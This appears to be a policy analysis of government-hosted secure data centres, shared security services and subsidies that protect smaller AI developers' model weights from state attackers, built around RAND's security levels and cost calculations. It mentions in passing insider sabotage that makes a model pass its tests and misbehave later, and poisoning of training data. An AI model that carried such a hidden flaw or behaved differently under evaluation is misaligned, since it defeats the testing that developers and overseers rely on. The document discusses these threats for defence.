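# Government-provided secure compute and shared security services for smaller AI developers

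## What government-provided security means and why smaller developers might need it

Government-provided security for AI is state help for companies that train advanced AI models, meant to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing or sabotaging their work. The state might run a guarded data centre where companies can train their models. For companies that keep their own facilities, it might simulate attacks to test their defences, warn them of threats or run background checks. It might also pay part of a company's security bill.

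Most public discussion concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Smaller developers also train their own advanced models and may face the same attackers, but they spend a small fraction of what frontier developers spend.

### What an attacker would steal

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training, which sets the weights, is far more expensive than running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to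 train it, and without the owner's monitoring and safeguards.

Weights are easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets because the file runs to terabytes and few people need to read all of it. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and a later RAND study describes research insights as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people. Securing the weights therefore protects the finished model but leaves much of the know-how exposed.

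A foreign state could use a stolen model in several ways. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, focuses on models that companies use internally and have not released. China's military already uses American models that anyone can download, so it would probably use stolen ones too. A model skilled at hacking could help a thief find undisclosed software flaws, and a model built to automate AI research could help train its successors. Stolen weights would also weaken US limits on chip exports to China, because a thief could use a large model's answers to train smaller ones that need fewer chips (distillation). An attacker inside the training process could also sabotage a model so that it passes its tests and misbehaves later.

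According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation needs only a model's answers to produce an imitation. The accusation is not evidence that anyone took weights, but firms that go to such lengths to imitate American models presumably want the weights too.

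### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who attack at random | Multifactor authentication: staff prove their identity with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
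| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders who abuse legitimate access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An air gap: physical separation of the weight store from outside networks |

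Each level includes everything below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but describes an SL5 system only as one for which someone could plausibly make that claim. The experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels but much less about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off all attackers, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

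*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of operation SL5 is meant to withstand as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The paper was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading laboratories and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The Task Force leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government.

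### How well the leading laboratories were protected in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the newspaper's finding that both companies stood at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the matter. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the same wording, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below SL3. All three accounts are based on the same newspaper story, so their agreement adds little evidence.

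*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier essay from about May 2026, offers better support. It puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 and credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, allowing only programs on an approved list to run. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

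The year's security incidents did not require the skills of an intelligence service. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights, but the access route had been open for several weeks. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security start-up Hacktron took control of two employee accounts at OpenAI in July.

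These reviews and incidents concern the richest companies in the field. The December reviews did not cover smaller developers, which have far less money and would probably have done no better.

### Why the leading laboratories stop short

A market failure occurs when firms each act sensibly in their own interest and the public ends up worse off than it could be. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, applied this idea to AI security in its comments on the US government's AI Action Plan. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses part of its commercial lead, but the rest of the harm falls on other people, including anyone a foreign state later attacks with the model's help. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

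Competition makes this worse, because strong security slows developers down as well as costing them money. Under the Task Force's draft, for example, large amounts of data leaving a weight store must travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several sites. A developer that accepts such limits falls behind rivals that do not. Stronger security could cost the companies dearly, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the December reviews.

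Advocates of light regulation argue that companies already have strong reasons to behave responsibly, since they too want to avoid Chinese dominance and technical catastrophe, and they own valuable model weights. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) answers that a commercial company cannot hold off a determined state. That may be right, but it concerns what companies are able to do and doesn't refute the point about their motives.

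Events in 2026 give more direct evidence about motives. Self-interest took the two leading companies to about SL3, a considerable achievement. Progress above that level has been slow, and lack of money is a poor explanation, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. In May, Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks to concentrate on many smaller fixes, and doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and was aiming to finish its broader hardening by July 2027. The postponement may have been good judgement, since a security system is only as strong as its weakest part and ordinary fixes may have done more good. But according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry.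 This fits the market-failure argument, which predicts that a company will accept a burden if its rivals accept it too.

One remedy would be to require a given security level by law. That might be enough for the largest companies, but it could put a smaller developer out of business.

### Why the burden is heavier for a smaller developer

A fixed cost stays about the same however large the developer is. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate protection costs $100 million a year. A company with an annual budget of $20 billion would spend half a per cent of it on protection. A company with a budget of $500 million would spend a fifth, leaving that much less for chips and researchers.

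Much of the security RAND calls for is a fixed cost. SL3 requires an elite, well-funded outside team to attack the company's systems. SL4 adds staff who can find unknown software flaws and have experience with intelligence agencies. These people cost about the same whether they defend one model or ten. Preparation for SL5 has to start years ahead because it involves facilities and hardware that a company cannot add quickly. Smaller companies don't necessarily face smaller attacks, since a state that wants a particular model can send the same 1,000 people against a company of 200.

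Smaller developers are at a disadvantage mainly at the higher security levels. RAND notes that companies get a good deal of basic protection by renting from modern cloud providers, who already spread their security costs over many customers. Some costs, such as those of guards and protected hardware, are not fixed but grow with the number of chips. Being small even helps a little with limiting access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access, which is easier to arrange in a company with few employees.

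Protecting the leading developers first is reasonable, since a spy agency might go for the best model and smaller developers seldom have it. That is a weaker reason to ignore everyone else, because a slightly older model with much weaker security may be the better target. RAND's test for whether weights need protection depends on what the model can do, regardless of who owns it. The same test excludes many small companies, because once a developer publishes its weights, guarding its own copies has no value, and a model without dangerous capabilities hardly justifies public money. The candidates for help are therefore a possibly small group of developers that keep their weights private, train models a state could put to harmful use, and cannot afford SL4 by themselves.

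### Three forms of help

**Hosted compute** means AI chips that outside developers use in a facility a government owns, pays for or secures. The body that runs the facility is the host, and the developers are its tenants. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national effort of this kind with a government-owned SL5 site. A more modest version would only run finished models, which RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes as buildable now with proven technology.

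**Shared security services**, such as attack testing, threat intelligence and staff vetting, are provided to developers in their own facilities. The Cipher Brief's article proposed that a lead federal agency provide them, on the model of a US Department of Energy programme that shares cyber-threat information with energy companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs an information-sharing channel for its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. That is probably true for the six members, but smaller developers outside the group would gain little unless the channels were opened to them.

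With a **subsidy**, the developer stays responsible for its own security and the government pays part of the cost. Arnold proposed treating security spending as a joint investment by the state, and the Institute for Progress proposed faster permits and easier financing for data centres in return for security commitments.

Hosting and shared testing spread a fixed cost over many developers, while a subsidy only changes who pays it. A host pays for one set of guards, shielded rooms and specialists that serves all its tenants, and a shared testing team spreads its cost in the same way on a smaller scale. Ten subsidised developers still need ten security teams, hired from the same small pool of people. A subsidy also cannot buy what only a state has, such as classified intelligence about who is attacking whom. Its one clear advantage is that the developer keeps its models in its own building,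 under its own control. A tenant gives up some of that control, and a programme has to decide how much.

### The decisions in order

Someone designing such a programme has to decide:

1. which security costs a host can take over and which stay with the developer;
2. whether sharing those costs narrows the gap with large companies enough to justify the effort;
3. which services to offer without any shared building;
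4. if there is to be a building, what it needs in order to resist state attackers;
5. how much of its design to copy from the data centres that commercial cloud companies run for secret government work;
6. what terms to offer tenants, given how US national laboratories have treated outside users;
7. which developers to admit, and how to divide the chips among them;
8. who owns, pays for and governs the facility;
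9. what the government may see of its tenants' models and data;
10. how many developers to support before the programme starts to speed up the race whose products it exists to protect.

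## Sorting security costs into those a host can carry and those a developer keeps

A host can take over a security measure if the measure protects something inside the host's building and the host can run it without managing the developer's staff or understanding the developer's code. A host can provide guards, for example, but it can't take over the job of noticing that a researcher has grown bitter and started copying files, which meets neither condition. The developer's residual security cost is what it still spends on measures that fail either condition.

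Hosting is worth less when the developer keeps more of the security costs. If a developer still needs a large security team after moving its chips into a government facility, it saves on buildings and guards but little on the specialists who are hardest to hire.

### The measures, sorted

RAND wrote its 2024 list of measures for companies that protect themselves and did not cover the role of governments, so the sorting below is an inference from what each measure involves. It assumes that the developer trains on the host's chips, employs its own researchers and keeps its own offices.

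| Category | The host can carry | Host and developer share | The developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Isolated servers, encryption, cables that cap outgoing data | The software through which staff reach the weights | Deciding who needs access; tracking copies outside the site |
| Physical site | Guards, locked entrances, searches for hidden devices, shielding | Entry lists and escorts for the developer's staff | Its own offices, and the homes and hotels where staff work |
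| Hardware | Buying and inspecting chips and servers | Terminals that connect staff to the site | Laptops, phones and office equipment |
| Networks | Separation from the internet; monitoring of the site's traffic | Investigating alerts | Email, chat and accounts outside the site |
| Software supply | Operating systems and a checked set of common packages | Screening code and data on their way in | Training code, unusual third-party libraries, outside contractors |
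| Staff | Vetting and supervising the site's own workers | Background checks on developer staff who use the site | Hiring, training and day-to-day watchfulness |
| Testing | Attacks on the building and its networks | Attacks that start from a tenant's account | Attacks on the developer's offices, staff and public services |
| Answers to users | Nothing, unless the host also runs the finished model | Limits on requests, if it does | Spotting misuse and closing accounts |

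### What a host can carry

Physical protection is the easiest security cost to shift to a host, but at the lower levels a developer can already rent it. RAND counts storage with a standard cloud provider as meeting its SL2 requirement for a guarded data centre. At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines must pass two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and guards must sweep for intruders about once an hour. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can isolate the weights well enough for SL4, though a more specialised one might. SL4 also requires that the customer's machines have at least a room of their own. A government host therefore adds little for a developer content with SL2, but at about SL4 it starts to offer protection that is scarce elsewhere.

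Large buyers are better placed to get security features built into chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out in their draft SL5 standard that chip makers have to design these features in before manufacturing, so a customer must ask for them years ahead. A company that buys a few thousand chips has little influence over those plans. A government that buys for many tenants may have more, though probably still less than the big cloud companies, which buy far larger volumes.

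Some of the equipment does not exist yet. For SL5, RAND recommended a sealed device that would hold the weights, run the model and never output the weights, but in 2024 it knew of no working example. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements by importance. Confidential computing, meaning chip features that keep weights encrypted from the machine's operator while in use, came fourth. Joint public and private investment in measures beyond any single company's reach came sixth, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI laboratories, but the specialists set the ranking. Developing such a module is close to a pure fixed cost, since every developer could use the finished design,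 and a government could fund it without building a data centre.

Hosting also adds a staffing cost. At SL3, RAND expects a developer to confirm that any supplier with access to its sensitive material protects it as well as the developer does. A host is such a supplier, so even a small tenant needs someone who can assess the security of a government facility. The check matters because a breach at a shared supplier can expose all its customers at once. According to RAND, the 2022 breach of Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, gave hackers access to 366 companies.

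### What host and developer have to split

The software through which staff reach the weights is the hardest item to assign. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants nobody to have direct read access to the weights under normal working conditions, because anyone who can read them can copy them. It offers three ways to let people work anyway:

- Staff use a few approved functions, for instance one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
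- Staff run any code they like on a server that can send out very little, such as 400 kilobytes an hour.
- Staff work freely on machines in a sealed room and carry no devices in or out.

At 400 kilobytes an hour, about 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year, roughly a third of one per cent of a one-terabyte model. A host can build that server and enforce the cap for every tenant. Approving functions is harder, because a harmless-looking function can leak the whole model. If an engineer calls it often enough, a function that returns a single weight will reveal them all, and so will one that scores the model against any measure the engineer chooses. Someone who understands the developer's code has to catch these functions, and if the host does it, the host has to read the code.

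Checking incoming data needs a similar split between host and developer. An attacker can corrupt a model by planting examples in the outside data it learns from. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks clear it, with people reviewing whatever the checks flag. They concede that the best detection available does not stop a sophisticated attacker. A host can run the staging area, but its reviewers won't know what a particular tenant's data should look like.

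Security testing is easier to divide between host and developer. One team can test the building's defenses on behalf of every tenant. RAND also wants testers to see the system's design and code and to use real employee credentials, so they can imitate a dishonest employee. That part of the work grows with the number of tenants, because each has its own code and staff.

### What stays with the developer

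A government can run a background check on a developer's researchers, but monitoring them afterwards is a job for their employer. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Most of those people were presumably colleagues rather than the kind of security staff a host would provide. A host also lacks personnel records, which the federal guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on describes as especially useful here because resentment and conflicts at work often precede insider crimes.

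Even a company with a strong reputation for security can fail to catch an insider threat. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that an engineer at Google had walked out the previous year with more than 500 documents on confidential chip designs. Moving Google's servers into a government building would not have helped unless the documents had moved too.

The developer also keeps the cost of securing its laptops and offices. RAND traces the start of a breach at LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, to a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at some laboratories still kept weights on their laptops. A host can end that practice by refusing to let weights out, but the laptops still hold code,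 passwords and messages.

SL5 would make offices much more expensive. Thiergart and colleagues allow staff to connect from a remote office, in San Francisco for example, only if the office is itself a shielded enclosure with guarded entrances and no wireless devices. A host could spread that cost by providing shared workrooms at its own site, if researchers were willing to travel there. Thiergart doubted they would be, and said that moving frontier engineers to the desert would be extremely hard. How much of the office cost a host can take over therefore depends partly on where its site is.

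A host can carry only part of the cost of securing training code. At SL4, RAND wants only approved applications to run on devices with access, and it expects the popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing one of these platforms, or writing a replacement, would take a very large effort. A host could do that work once for all its tenants, and this may be the most valuable software service it could offer. But it could not keep up with the code that a research team changes every day, or with the obscure libraries that individual researchers need at short notice.

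Research ideas are the hardest asset to protect by hosting them in a secure facility. Some of the most important take only a few sentences to explain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 44 ways to steal them, six of which were specific to ideas, including approaching former employees and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation. Specialists consulted for the paper ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the most serious threat. A stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips and engineers to exploit it, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

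The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. This may be awkward for a smaller developer, where the same dozen people often design, train and test a model, although having few employees helps here too.

For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. For SL4, it suggests about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience with state hackers. In a company of 200, the SL4 team would equal half the workforce. A host could employ some of those people on its tenants' behalf, but RAND doesn't say how many of the 100 would look after servers rather than staff, offices and code. That split is probably the most important missing number for estimating the cost left to the developer.

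A few security duties belong to the developer's management. At SL4, RAND recommends that the company vet its investors, who could otherwise press for access, and let its security team veto product decisions. A host could hold that veto only if it helped run the company.

### One model's path through the site and out of it

RAND names five settings in which a developer must protect weights: training, research on the trained model, use by its own staff, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. A developer of 200 people might train a model at a hosted site that meets SL4 and keep ordinary offices elsewhere.

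1. Researchers try out ideas on small models, probably on rented cloud chips. Nobody would bother to steal these models, but the ideas that work will shape the large one. Outside the site: methods.
2. The team assembles its code and data and sends them in for screening. Copies remain on the developer's own systems. Outside the site: methods. This is also an attacker's main chance to send something harmful in.
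3. The host's chips run the main training. The weights come into existence inside the site and stay there, while engineers follow progress through logs and charts that reveal something about how the training works. Outside the site: methods.
4. Staff refine the model and test it, which produces several versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists some that laboratories keep for internal purposes, including versions without safeguards and versions deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. If the site has no room for this work, the versions go to other servers. Outside the site: methods, and possibly weights in their most dangerous form.
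5. Employees use the model for coding and research. If it runs at the site, only its answers need to leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with access to all the company's code may show employees secrets that they have no clearance to see. Outside the site: methods and answers.
6. The developer opens the model to the public and copies the weights to commercial data centres that can handle the traffic. Outside the site: methods, answers and weights.
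7. A large customer wants the model on its own machines, and the developer ships a copy. Outside the site: everything, including weights in a building that the developer doesn't control.

*CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights in chip memory, explains why the copies of a model that serve the public are attractive targets. The cloud company owns the servers and the connections between chips, and its other customers may share network segments or even physical machines. Weights change constantly during training, but a model in service keeps the same weights in memory for long periods, so an attacker who can see only fragments can return repeatedly and piece them together.

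RAND warns that a thief can steal a model's weights from an otherwise comprehensive security system if less secure copies exist. An intelligence service that cannot break into the SL4 site can wait until the model is deployed and then try the cloud provider. For some purposes, it doesn't need to steal the weights, because distillation gets around weight security entirely, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes.

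Hosted training still has three benefits. It protects the weights during the months before release, when a stolen copy would be worth most. It can protect models that the company never releases, if the host also runs them. Finally, it makes sabotage harder, and this benefit lasts after release because every copy would contain any flaw planted during training.

Thiergart and colleagues expect models kept for internal use to matter more over time, as laboratories get a growing share of their value from automating their own research. That may be true of the leading companies, but a smaller developer usually needs paying customers soon after training ends, so its model will be exposed sooner and it will benefit less from a site that only handles training.

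A host could also run the finished model. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres does this with one-way data links and software that rarely changes, but RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects because its restrictions make it poorly suited to general use. The host might run a developer's most dangerous model in such a data centre for a few approved customers, while the developer sells a weaker one through ordinary clouds. Confidential computing offers partial protection in those clouds, but it does not replace guards. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial versions still did not guarantee protection against someone with physical access to the chips. A programme that pays only for training should tell its tenants and funders that its protection against theft largely ends when the model is released.

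### Research time lost to security rules

Developers also keep an unbilled burden, because security rules slow researchers down. Specialists disagree about how much. Among the RAND study's experts, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to it. RAND offers no measurements that would settle the disagreement.

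Compartmentalisation probably slows research most, because it affects every conversation. Thiergart told the 2025 conference that the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that American security clearances take too long for the industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity when protecting ideas than when protecting weights, because guarding ideas at the highest levels means restricting travel and communication as well as server access.

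Other rules affect particular kinds of work. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding wherever weights are present, so a researcher cannot type a command, see how the model responds and try something else. Each script must pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs. RAND's SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. These rules would most hinder research on models' internal workings, which includes much safety research, because its usual tools read the weights in full and can produce large amounts of data.

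Several of the same specialists reply that good design can remove much of the friction. RAND argues that well-made restricted interfaces significantly reduce the trade-off between security and productivity. Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules only to the small zone that holds the weights. They surround it with a larger network, also cut off from the internet, where researchers can test ideas quickly and AI systems can run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* advises companies to survey their staff about how stricter rules would change their work and to design the rules around the answers.

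This reply is convincing for routine work. Most people who use a model only need to send it text and read the result, and a restricted interface does that well. The reply is weaker for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which functions will be useful. There is also little experience to draw on, though Anthropic's isolated-network prototypes may provide some of the first real figures.

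A host can pay for good interfaces once and offer them to every tenant, but each developer still loses the research time that the remaining security rules take up. If those rules slow 100 researchers by a tenth, the developer loses the work of ten people. Before asking developers to commit a major training run, a host could have a few of their researchers do a month of ordinary work under the planned rules and record how long each experiment takes from idea to result.

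## Calculating how far sharing narrows the cost gap

How much a smaller developer gains from hosting depends on how much of its budget security would otherwise take up. Call the developer's total annual spending S. Its security bill has a fixed part, F, which pays for such things as a team of attack testers. The other part, vS, grows with the business and covers shielding for each extra rack of chips, guards for each extra hall and research time lost to security rules. Dividing the whole bill by S gives the share of the budget that goes on security:

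**security share = F/S + v**

The first term, F/S, shrinks as the company grows, while the second stays the same, so F/S accounts for the whole disadvantage of being small in this formula.

### A worked example

Suppose that F is $100 million a year and v is 5 per cent. These values and the host's figures below are illustrative. The table gives the security share for three sizes of developer, first without help and then with a host that takes over 70 per cent of F.

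| Annual spending | No help | Host takes over 70% of F | The same, with a $20m joining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 55% | 20% | 30% |
| $2 billion | 10% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| $20 billion | 5.5% | 5.15% | 5.25% |

Without help, the smallest developer's share is 49.5 percentage points above the largest developer's. With a host, the difference is 14.85 points, which is 70 per cent less. The v terms cancel out, so the difference between any two developers' shares is F multiplied by (1/S₁ − 1/S₂). Cutting F by 70 per cent therefore cuts the difference by 70 per cent, whatever F is.

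The last column adds the cost of becoming a tenant. The developer has to get its staff vetted, isolate its systems from those of other tenants and equip people to work through the site's terminals. A membership fee would count here too. The host removes $70 million of fixed cost, but joining costs $20 million a year, so the gap narrows by half. The joining cost amounts to ten percentage points for the smallest developer and a tenth of a point for the largest.

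Cutting the joining cost by a dollar saves a tenant as much as having the host take over another dollar of F, and it may be easier to do. For example, a host that accepts one background check for all its services saves every tenant money without taking on new duties.

### Replacing the assumptions with published figures

AI developers rarely publish their security budgets, so the best evidence on F comes from institutions that already guard secrets against foreign states. One is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) shows that in the 2026 fiscal year Livermore received $100.6 million for Defense Nuclear Security, which covers guards and physical protection, and $84.4 million for information technology and cybersecurity. The combined $185 million was 7 per cent of the laboratory's $2.65 billion budget.

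Livermore is an imperfect stand-in. The second figure is too high because it includes ordinary computing, but some security costs, such as secure construction, are probably elsewhere in the budget. Still, the comparison suggests that $100 million is a reasonable order of magnitude for F, and perhaps a low one.

Between 2025 and 2026, Livermore's total budget fell by 6 per cent, while its two security lines together rose by 8 per cent. The government's request for 2027 would raise the total by 21 per cent and the security lines by only 7 per cent. A mostly fixed cost would follow this pattern, but three years of one laboratory's budget are weak evidence, and politics affects all of these numbers.

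Finding a value for v is harder. One approach is to compare the price of an ordinary data centre with that of one built for classified work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front. Amazon has announced an investment of up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts for US government customers, including in its Secret and Top Secret cloud regions. That is also about $38 billion per gigawatt, which would imply that protecting classified work costs almost nothing extra.

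The comparison is too crude to support that. The Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. A security premium of 5 per cent would be about $2 billion, too small to detect when the estimates differ this much. Amazon's figure is also a ceiling, and some of the capacity is for less sensitive government work. State-grade protection probably doesn't double the cost of a data centre, but v could be 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

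*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives better figures for what developers spend, based on stock-market filings from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and Denain and Wu's earlier estimate for OpenAI. No American programme would admit the Chinese companies, but their filings are among the few detailed accounts of a smaller developer's spending. The table adds Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic and applies the formula with v at 5 per cent.

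| Developer and period | Compute spending | Security share, F = $100m | Security share, F = $185m | Hosted, F = $100m, with joining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141m (research and development) | 76% | 136% | 40% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216m (research and development) | 51% | 91% | 28% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5bn (research and development) | 7% | 8.7% | 6% |
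| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | nearly $40bn (all compute and infrastructure) | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.1% |

A share above 100 per cent means that the developer could not pay for the protection. The shares for the two smaller companies are overestimates, however, because compute is only part of S. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model, with most of the rest going on research staff. If the same held at MiniMax, its total would be roughly $210 million to $300 million, and security would take 38 to 53 per cent of it instead of 76 per cent. That is still far more than any company would choose to spend.

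Growth can reduce a company's security share without a host. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, when the formula would have put its security share at about 28 per cent. A host would have brought that down to about 17 per cent. By late 2026 Anthropic's spending was about ninety times higher and the share was close to 5 per cent. A company that stays small would need hosting indefinitely, but one that grows this fast would need it for only a few years, which is a reason to give each tenant a fixed term and review it.

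### How many tenants a site needs

The host has a fixed cost of its own. Suppose that security at a shared site costs $400 million a year before anyone moves in, and $20 million more for each tenant. In return, each tenant stops spending the $70 million that the host takes over. The site saves money overall when

**number of tenants > 400 / (70 − 20) = 8**

With four tenants, the site costs $480 million a year and replaces $280 million of private spending. With twelve, it costs $640 million and replaces $840 million, saving $200 million a year.

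This calculation leaves out what each tenant spends on joining, which does not appear in the host's accounts. If joining costs each tenant $20 million, the net saving per tenant falls from $50 million to $30 million, and the site needs fourteen tenants to come out ahead.

The United States may not have eight developers that need SL4 and cannot afford it alone, and most other countries certainly don't. Recruiting more developers to fill the building would also affect the AI race.

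The break-even number also depends on the assumptions. If the site's fixed cost were $200 million, four tenants would be enough. If each tenant cost the host $45 million, because its code and staff needed individual attention, the number would rise to sixteen. The most promising way to lower the break-even number is to put the chips inside a site that already has guards and fences. Livermore, for example, already budgets for physical protection, and a new hall there would add to that cost without duplicating it. Partly for this reason, Nevo proposed that a feasibility study look at existing government and commercial facilities. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, so reusing the fence and guards may save more than reusing an old computer hall.

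The $70 million is a saving only if the tenant would otherwise have spent it. A developer with a budget of $200 million almost certainly would not, and would operate with weaker security instead. For such tenants, the site provides protection that would not otherwise exist, so its cost should be compared with the cost of providing that protection in other ways. With four tenants, the site costs $120 million per developer, and the government would spend much less by giving each developer $70 million to buy the same protection for itself. With eight tenants, the two options cost the same.

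A designer might still choose the building with fewer than eight tenants, because a subsidy cannot buy classified intelligence or enlarge the small pool of specialists. These are good reasons to build, but a designer who relies on them should not also promise savings.

Delay can cost more than security does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a commercial 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would cost its owner $543 million, and opening three months late $178 million, mostly in lost revenue from renting out chips. A government site would not earn the same revenue, but its tenants would still be waiting for chips. If the figures carry over, a one-year delay would use up nearly three years of savings at the twelve-tenant site. Secure construction takes longer than ordinary construction,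 so the designer should include the delay in the estimate from the start.

### Separating the two subsidies

A hosted site gives its tenants both protection and chips, which are easy to confuse because tenants receive them together.

Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the Nvidia chips in their study. At those prices, a tenant using 5,000 chips around the clock for a year would pay between $66 million and $131 million on the open market. If the site provides the chips free, this compute subsidy is probably worth more to the tenant than the $50 million it gains from the security after joining costs. Some developers would apply for the chips and put up with the security rules to get them.

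If the host charges the market rate for chips, the developers that still apply will be those that want the protection, and the host will learn how many there are. The government can subsidize compute for smaller developers through a separate grant, which they can spend at the site or elsewhere. If the host does discount the chips, it should at least record their market price, so that nobody later mistakes the effect of a compute subsidy for evidence that shared security works.

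The percentage that security adds to the cost of a site depends on the site's size. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 million per megawatt each year, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site costs $850 million a year to own and run, and security for eight tenants, at $560 million, would add about two-thirds. A one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, and the same security would add less than 7 per cent, although a larger site would also need more guards and shielding.

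Uncertainty about how long servers last can then affect the cost more than the whole security budget does. Epoch AI calculates that the gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if its servers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. The difference is fifteen times the $400 million assumed here for the host's fixed security. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to need "tens of billions in funding", but an ordinary one-gigawatt site already costs $38 billion, so we can't tell from his figure how much of the money would go on security.

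### Whether security or chips is the larger barrier

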